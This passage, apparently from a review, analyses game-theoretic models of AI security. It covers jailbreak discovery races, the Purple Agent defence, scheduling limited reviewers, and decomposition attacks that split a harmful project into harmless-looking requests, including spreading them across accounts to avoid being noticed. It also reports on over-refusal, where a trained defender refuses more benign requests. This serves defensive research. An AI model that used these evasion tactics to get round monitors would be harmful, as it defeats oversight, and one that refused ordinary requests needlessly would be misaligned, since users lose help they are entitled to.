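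As in the later game, attacks increase and then decrease as the defence improves. But the two models can differ on whether partial protection is worthwhile. In Ebel and Mitra's model, a small change in the starting vulnerability can switch the best choice from full deterrence to no spending. In the discovery race with a fixed repair rate, the best spending changes gradually as its price changes. Whether a developer should aim for full deterrence or spend nothing can therefore depend on the assumed curves, which neither paper estimates from data.

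### A leader-follower game within a conversation

Han and Zhu also treat the defender as the leader, but within a single conversation. The attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 1 if there is a jailbreak, and both get zero otherwise. In principle, the defender could solve the game backwards from the last message, choosing each reply based on what the attacker's best follow-up would achieve. There are far too many possible messages to do this, so their defence, the Purple Agent, explores only a sample of them.

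When a prompt gets a safe reply or a redirection, the agent simulates some follow-ups an attacker might send and stores those that cause a jailbreak. It also stores every prompt that has actually caused one. It blocks any new prompt very close in meaning to a stored one, without passing it to the model.

On DeepSeek-V3, an automated attacker guided by its earlier successes found an average of 79.0 jailbreaks in 200 rounds without the defence and 39.4 with it. The benefit was smaller on some other models. In 100 rounds, jailbreaks fell from 36.0 to 23.4 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 33.8 to 27.2 on Llama 3.1 70B. Halving the number of jailbreaks is useful if each one does separate harm, but an attacker who needs only one answer would still get it.

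Han and Zhu say the defence moves the game towards a "local equilibrium", in which small changes to a blocked prompt rarely help the attacker. Their definition uses the average success of nearby prompts. If one nearby prompt in 100 works, the average is 0.01, and the area counts as almost stable. The attacker could still gain by finding that prompt, so this is not an equilibrium in the ordinary sense.

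Their payoffs also make refusing every prompt a perfect strategy, because the defender loses nothing by blocking a conversation. The Purple Agent doesn't refuse every prompt, and Han and Zhu argue that it is precise because it blocks few of them, but they don't report testing how often it blocks ordinary users. Penalizing unnecessary refusals would make both the game and the results more useful to a developer.

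### How deterrence can fail

In the discovery race, the developer knows exactly what the attacker stands to gain. If a developer misjudges this, deterrence can fail. In the example, raising m and μ to 10 deters an attacker who values access at $100,000 a month. An attacker who values it at $400,000 would choose an effort of 10 and succeed half the time. Real attackers have different aims and budgets, so a defence will usually deter only some of them. Ebel and Mitra add that either side could spread false estimates of its gains or losses to push the other into a bad decision.

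The attacker also has to know how good the defence is. Suppose m and μ are 10 but the attacker believes they are still 4. They will choose an effort of 6 and break in 37.5% of the time. They lose $2,250 on average, but the developer still suffers the break-ins. A developer that wants to deter attackers should therefore consider publishing how quickly it finds and repairs weaknesses, which it can do without revealing any that are still open. Even then, some attackers won't respond in the way that pays them most.

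The model also assumes that harm grows with the length of the break-in. This is reasonable for an attacker who controls someone's agent or keeps using a jailbreak for many tasks, but not for one who needs a single dangerous answer, because blocking the jailbreak later can't take the answer back. If a break-in were worth a fixed $25,000 to the attacker in the example, however soon the developer repaired it, faster repair wouldn't deter them, and the developer would have to raise m to 25 instead. The model could then make spending on repair look much more valuable than it is.

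The game also includes only one weakness and ends when the developer finds it. If an attacker could use the same tools and accounts to search for ten weaknesses at once, the possible gain would be ten times as large for the same cost, and mμ would have to reach 1,000 instead of 100. Sharing a jailbreak with other attackers could raise the threshold in the same way. Majumdar and Chavan suggest extending the game to repeated rounds in which both sides learn and some repairs fail.

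They describe their parameters as "illustrative rather than calibrated to empirical attack data". They solved the game for 25,921 combinations of costs, and their simulations closely matched the formulas. Like Wu and colleagues' simulations, these check the algebra but don't show how real attackers behave.

Some of the parameters are measurable. Tests of what it costs to find a jailbreak help estimate c_A and r, but not v. A developer's incident records could show how long repairs take, and the share of weaknesses that attackers found first estimates ra/(ra + m). Undetected break-ins would bias that estimate downwards. If attackers were first to find 30 of 100 known weaknesses, the estimate would be 30%, but if they had also exploited 30 other weaknesses undetected, the true share would be 60 of 130, or 46%.

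## Dividing limited checks when the attacker is uncertain

The discovery race involves a single weakness, and the developer knows what the attacker stands to gain. Real developers have many things to protect, too few people to check them all, and only a rough idea of who might attack. *Security games* are leader-follower games about dividing limited checks among many targets. In the basic version, the attacker is perfectly rational and the defender knows what each target is worth to the attacker. Researchers have also studied attackers who make mistakes and attackers who look like ordinary users.

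### One reviewer for two services

Suppose a developer runs a coding agent and a chatbot, and has one reviewer, who can watch only one of them each day. An attacker gains 10 by misusing the coding agent when it is unwatched, 4 by misusing the chatbot when it is unwatched, and nothing by misusing the one being watched. The attacker knows how often the reviewer watches each one, but not which one the reviewer is watching today.

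If the reviewer watches the coding agent with probability p, the attacker can expect to gain:

- 10(1 − p) by attacking the coding agent
- 4p by attacking the chatbot

The attacker will choose the service with the larger average gain, so the developer should make the two gains equal. That happens at p = 10/14, or 0.714, where the attacker gains 2.86 on average from either service. The attacker would gain 4 by going to the chatbot if the reviewer always watched the coding agent, and 5 on average by going to the coding agent if the reviewer split the time evenly.

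*Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) surveys the general model. Each target has four payoffs, one for each side when it is covered and one for each when it isn't. The two sides' payoffs needn't add up to zero. Most models assume that the payoffs from an attack don't depend on which other targets the defender was guarding. This simplification helps researchers solve very large games, including an airport screening problem with more than 10³³ possible defender strategies.

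### The record in airports, ports and railways

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a security game in 2007 to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrols. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), who helped develop this system and several later ones, report in *AI for Social Impact* that airport safety experts set the payoffs based on how many people an attack could kill. The police used the system for about ten years. They seized more guns and drugs after introducing it, but attacks are so rare that nobody could tell whether it prevented any.

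The US Federal Air Marshal Service adopted a similar system in 2009, and the Coast Guard later used one for harbour patrols. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the system removed predictable patterns from its Boston patrols and sent more patrols to high-value sites. Perrault and colleagues note that crews also reported more illicit activity with no extra boats. These results are encouraging, but crews could also have reported more because they had started looking harder.

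*Security Applications*, a 2009 article on these deployments, gives three reasons why better evidence is scarce: security agencies keep their evaluations secret, it may be unethical to give some places weaker protection for an experiment, and researchers can't control things like the number of planned attacks. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) counts only one system as truly evaluated in the field, a scheduler for ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro.

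Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues ran the Metro experiment over 21 weekdays in 2013. Pairs of officers followed game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and random ones on 10, without knowing which kind they had. They caught an average of 15.52 fare evaders per half hour with the game-theoretic schedules and 9.55 with the random ones, a statistically significant difference. Officers could leave a schedule for a more promising spot, and they did so on eight of the ten random days but never on the game-theoretic days, so the random schedules had some help from the officers' own judgment.

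However, the officers also checked 97 passengers per half hour with the game-theoretic schedules, compared with 61 with the random ones. About 16% of the passengers checked were evading the fare in both cases, so nearly all of the gain came from sending officers where there were more people. A schedule that just sent them to the busiest stations might have done as well, but Delle Fave and colleagues had no time to test one. They also doubt that riders had time to learn the patrol pattern. The experiment is good evidence that the game-theoretic schedules beat random ones, but it didn't test their main theoretical advantage, which is that they keep working after people have studied them.

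Other field tests have similar gaps. In *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014), 80 officers took part in a counter-terrorism exercise at ten stations. Observers rated the game-theoretic schedule above a human-made one on 11 of 12 questions, but they were rating how secure the stations seemed, and the officers always used the human-made schedule first. In a Ugandan national park, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre in areas a model had marked high-risk as in areas it had marked low-risk. This supports the model's predictions about poachers, but not game-theoretic patrol schedules based on those predictions.

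Kim and colleagues credit security games with saving the US government more than $100 million. One of the two studies they cite, *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (Farrow and von Winterfeldt, 2020), estimates large net benefits from the airport and air marshal systems. But its estimates assume rationality, and it reports large uncertainty about how much the systems reduced risk.

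### Proposals for AI developers

In February 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed using security games at three stages of an AI model's life. They ran no experiments, so the evidence for security games still comes from patrols and inspections.

For training, Kim and colleagues propose a way to guard against people who corrupt the data. Many developers pay workers to compare a model's answers, then train the model to prefer the better ones. Kim and colleagues cite research in which corrupting 1% to 5% of these comparisons noticeably changed a model's behaviour. A developer can't recheck every comparison, so it would recheck a random selection, with a higher chance of picking comparisons that come from workers who behave oddly or that have a large effect on the model.

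For evaluation, the targets are subjects such as coding, medicine and law, and the defender has a limited number of reviewers to divide among them. The defender uses the game to decide how much effort each subject gets, and the reviewers then do ordinary red teaming. For deployment, the developer decides which of several models handles each kind of task, expecting attackers to attack the tasks given to weaker models.

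Unlike the reviewer in the two-service example, AI reviewers often miss attacks. Suppose the reviewer stops only half of the attacks on the service under review. The attacker then gains 10(1 − 0.5p) from the coding agent and 4(1 − 0.5(1 − p)) from the chatbot. The coding agent is the better target even if it is always under review, so the developer should always review it, which limits the attacker's gain to 5. Reviewing it with the earlier probability of 0.714 would let the attacker gain 6.43. In this example, randomising helps only if the reviewer stops more than 60% of attacks on the service under review.

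The advice also changes if nobody is choosing the target. Kim and colleagues suggest that the "attacker" in an evaluation game could stand for uncertainty about where a model will fail. But accidental failures don't shift to whichever service is unreviewed. If failures are equally likely in both services whatever the reviewer does, and the reviewer catches all of them in the service under review, always watching the coding agent reduces the average loss to 2, compared with 2.86 for the mixture that is best against a strategic attacker.

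Kim and colleagues acknowledge several other obstacles. A language model's range of tasks is open-ended, unlike an airport's fixed list of terminals. Some failures appear only when several models interact. Developers would also need to estimate how much harm each corrupted example or missed failure would cause.

### Attackers who make mistakes

A perfectly rational attacker always picks the best target, however small its advantage. Under *quantal response*, better targets are only more likely to be chosen. If U_j is the attacker's expected gain from target j, then

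P(attacker chooses j) = exp(λU_j) / Σ exp(λU_k)

where the sum covers all the targets. The number λ measures how reliably the attacker picks better options. At λ = 0 the choice is completely random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. When the reviewer splits the time evenly between the two services, attacking the coding agent is worth 5 and attacking the chatbot is worth 2. The attacker then chooses the coding agent 82% of the time if λ is 0.5, and 99.8% of the time if λ is 2.

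A developer can take advantage of these mistakes, but the benefit may be small. If λ is 0.5, the reviewer should watch the coding agent about 78% of the time instead of 71%, which lowers the attacker's average gain from 2.86 to 2.76. If the attacker turned out to be perfectly rational, they would attack the chatbot and gain 3.12.

Mistakes matter more when several targets look equally good to the attacker but attacks on them would harm the defender by different amounts. An example from Sinha and colleagues has four targets and enough guards to cover two at a time. The table shows the standard solution.

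| Target | Attacker's payoff if unguarded | Attacker's payoff if guarded | Share of time guarded | Defender's average payoff if attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 50% | −0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | 33% | −1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | −4 | 50% | −1.50 |
| 4 | 10 | −5 | 67% | −4.67 |

Every target is worth zero to the attacker on average, so the attacker is indifferent between them. The standard solution assumes that the attacker then picks the target that is best for the defender, here target 1, so the defender expects to lose only 0.5. The defender would lose 2.08 on average if the attacker picked at random, and 4.67 if the attacker picked target 4.

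The usual justification is that the defender can break the tie by guarding target 1 slightly less. If the guards covered it 49% of the time, it would be worth 0.02 to the attacker, and a perfectly rational attacker would always choose it. But an attacker with λ = 2 would choose it about 26% of the time, barely more often than if it picked targets at random.

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, an August study of deception in computer networks, examine this problem. The defender places decoys at random among machines with known security flaws, and the attacker picks a machine to attack. In a simulated network of eight machines, the defender's payoff was as follows:

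| How the defender places decoys | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|
| Best against a perfectly rational attacker | −49 |
| Best against a quantal attacker with λ = 2 | −50 |
| Uniformly at random | −87 |
| Always on the most valuable machine | −107 |

Both strategic solutions did far better than the simple rules. Protecting only the most valuable machine was worst because the attacker could attack a different one. The one-point gap between the strategic solutions doesn't show that the first is better, because each was tested against the kind of attacker it was designed for.

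Rahman and colleagues therefore tested both against the same quantal attackers, including on a network of 16 machines with several near-identical copies. The quantal solution did better in all 144 comparisons, even when the defender had assumed the wrong λ. With one version of the standard severity scores for software flaws, its advantage on the larger network was less than half a point, on payoffs of about −77. With an older version of the scores, the advantage was much larger. The solution for a perfectly rational attacker was expected to get −63 but got about −80, because it assumed that the attacker would break ties in the defender's favour. The quantal solution got about −66 when λ was 2.

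How the researchers scored the targets therefore mattered more than the exact value of λ. The study's headline gains of 46% to 175% come from additional settings with rescaled payoffs, and are much larger than these results suggest. The quantal solution also lost slightly to attackers who nearly always picked the single best target. All the attackers were simulated and attacked only once, and the study did not involve AI models. It therefore supports the general lesson about ties more than any particular defence for a chatbot.

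### Harmful projects split into harmless requests

In all of these games, the defender knows it is facing an attacker. An AI developer usually doesn't know whether a user is an attacker, because most people who ask about chemistry or computer security have ordinary reasons. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) studies a game in which the defender doesn't know whether each user is malicious or benign. A malicious user splits a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, and succeeds if the combined answers are harmful.

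Suppose the same request would help a benign user in one conversation and complete a harmful project in another. A defender that sees only the current request must answer it with the same probability, p, in both cases. The malicious user can send the earlier requests that lead up to it, so the project succeeds with probability at least p. A defender that never allows harm must therefore set p to zero and refuse the benign user too. If the defender accepts a 5% chance of harm, it can answer the request at most 5% of the time.

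Remembering a fixed number of recent requests doesn't always solve the problem. If the defender remembers the last ten, the request that reveals the user's purpose may have come just before them.

A defender with a longer memory can do better. Before each reply, it works out whether answering could lead to harm even if it refused everything afterwards, and refuses if so. This rule prevents all harm in the model because the defender gives its last real answer only after establishing that answering is safe if only refusals follow. If it never gives a real answer, no harm occurs, because the proof assumes that a conversation of only refusals is harmless. The defender doesn't need to store the whole conversation, only enough information to apply the rule.

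The rule can still be demanding, because if m different pieces matter, the memory may need to distinguish 2^m situations, about a million for 20 pieces. Storing the current situation takes only 20 yes-or-no entries, so the harder problem is recognising which combinations are dangerous. If the defender can find out only by testing combinations one at a time, it may need about a million tests. But if adding more pieces never makes a dangerous combination safe, a single test of all the pieces so far is enough.

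A real memory would also make errors. La Malfa and colleagues show that if it wrongly treats a dangerous situation as safe at a rate of at most δ, the chance of harm over N requests is at most Nδ. With a 1% error rate and 20 requests, that limit is 20%. The 1% has to hold even for the situations the memory handles worst, because an attacker will look for them. Wrongly treating safe situations as dangerous leads to refusals of benign users, and reduces the help they get roughly in proportion to the error rate.

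The most questionable assumption is that benign users never need an answer in a situation that the rule classifies as dangerous. A student and a malicious user may ask the same series of questions, and then even a defender with perfect memory can't tell them apart. The model also allows several attackers to work together, but only in a conversation that the defender can follow from start to finish. Someone who spreads requests over several accounts, or over several companies' models, could prevent the defender from seeing the whole series.

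La Malfa and colleagues require the defender to prevent harm from every malicious user, however rare such users are. A developer could instead weigh the probabilities. Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious, and a series of requests is 100 times as common among malicious users as among benign ones. Only about 1% of the users who send it are malicious, so refusing is worthwhile only if answering a malicious user does more than about 100 times as much harm as answering a benign user does good.

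The paper's experiments didn't test the memory rule. The researchers trained attacking and defending versions of three open models against each other in conversations of several messages. They then tested the trained defenders against an attacker without this training. On a public collection of requests called WildJailbreak, the results for two of the models, in percent, were:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, before → after | Benign requests refused, before → after |
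|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 15.4 → 7.3 | 1.4 → 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 42.1 → 36.2 | 0.1 → 10.6 |

Gemma's training increased refusals of benign requests by more percentage points than it reduced successful attacks. Since benign users far outnumber attackers, that would be a bad trade-off for most uses. Qwen did better. On requests similar to its training data, successful attacks fell from 17.0% to 7.7%, and it refused only 0.3% of benign requests.

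### Estimating payoffs and behaviour

Airport experts could tie payoffs to passenger numbers, but AI developers have no such obvious measure. They do have records of what attackers and red teams try. Rahman and colleagues suggest estimating λ from attackers' observed choices. Suppose the reviewer again splits the time evenly, so that the two services are worth 5 and 2 to an attacker, and 80 of 100 red-team members choose the coding agent. Their odds of choosing it are 4 to 1, so

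λ = ln(4) / (5 − 2) ≈ 0.46

with a 95% confidence range of about 0.30 to 0.63. But if the real difference in value were 6 instead of 3, the same choices would give a λ of 0.23. The records reveal only λ multiplied by the difference in payoffs. That is enough to predict which service attackers will choose at the current level of checking, but a developer still has to estimate separately how much harm each attack would do. A value of λ from one game also can't be used in another with payoffs on a different scale.

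Red-team members may also have different goals from real attackers. A tester who gets a bonus for breaking the chatbot will attack it, regardless of its value to a criminal. Learning about attackers from jailbreak logs and red-team records is one of the unsolved problems that Kim and colleagues list.

Incident records come from real attackers but leave out undetected attacks. Perrault and colleagues faced the same problem with poaching, because rangers can miss snares and find none in places they don't visit. Suppose reviewers watch the coding agent 70% of the time and the chatbot 30%, and catch every attack on the service they are watching. If each service suffers 100 attacks, the records will show 70 against the coding agent and 30 against the chatbot. Dividing each count by the share of time under review gives the true figure of 100 for both. Randomising checks is worthwhile even if attackers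 never study the schedule, because a developer who never checks a service learns nothing about attacks on it.

A defender can also learn by changing the checks and watching how attackers respond. Sinha and colleagues describe methods that are guaranteed to find the best strategy after a manageable number of changes, even if the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants. The guarantee assumes a rational attacker. A developer would also have to accept some successful attacks while learning, which is tolerable for spam but not for help with weapons.

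If the payoffs are wrong, the calculated schedule can be worse than a simple one. Suppose misusing the chatbot is worth 8 to the attacker instead of 4. A reviewer who follows the calculated schedule, watching the coding agent 71.4% of the time, lets the attacker gain 5.71. Splitting the time evenly would limit the gain to 5. In this example, the calculated schedule is worse than an even split whenever the chatbot's true value is above 7.

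A developer who knows only that the value lies between 4 and 8 can plan for the worst case. Watching the coding agent 55.6% of the time limits the attacker to 4.44 throughout that range. If the value is really 4, the attacker gets 1.59 more than under the best schedule, and if it is 8, the attacker gets 1.27 less than under the original one. The choice between the two schedules depends on how much the developer trusts its original estimate.
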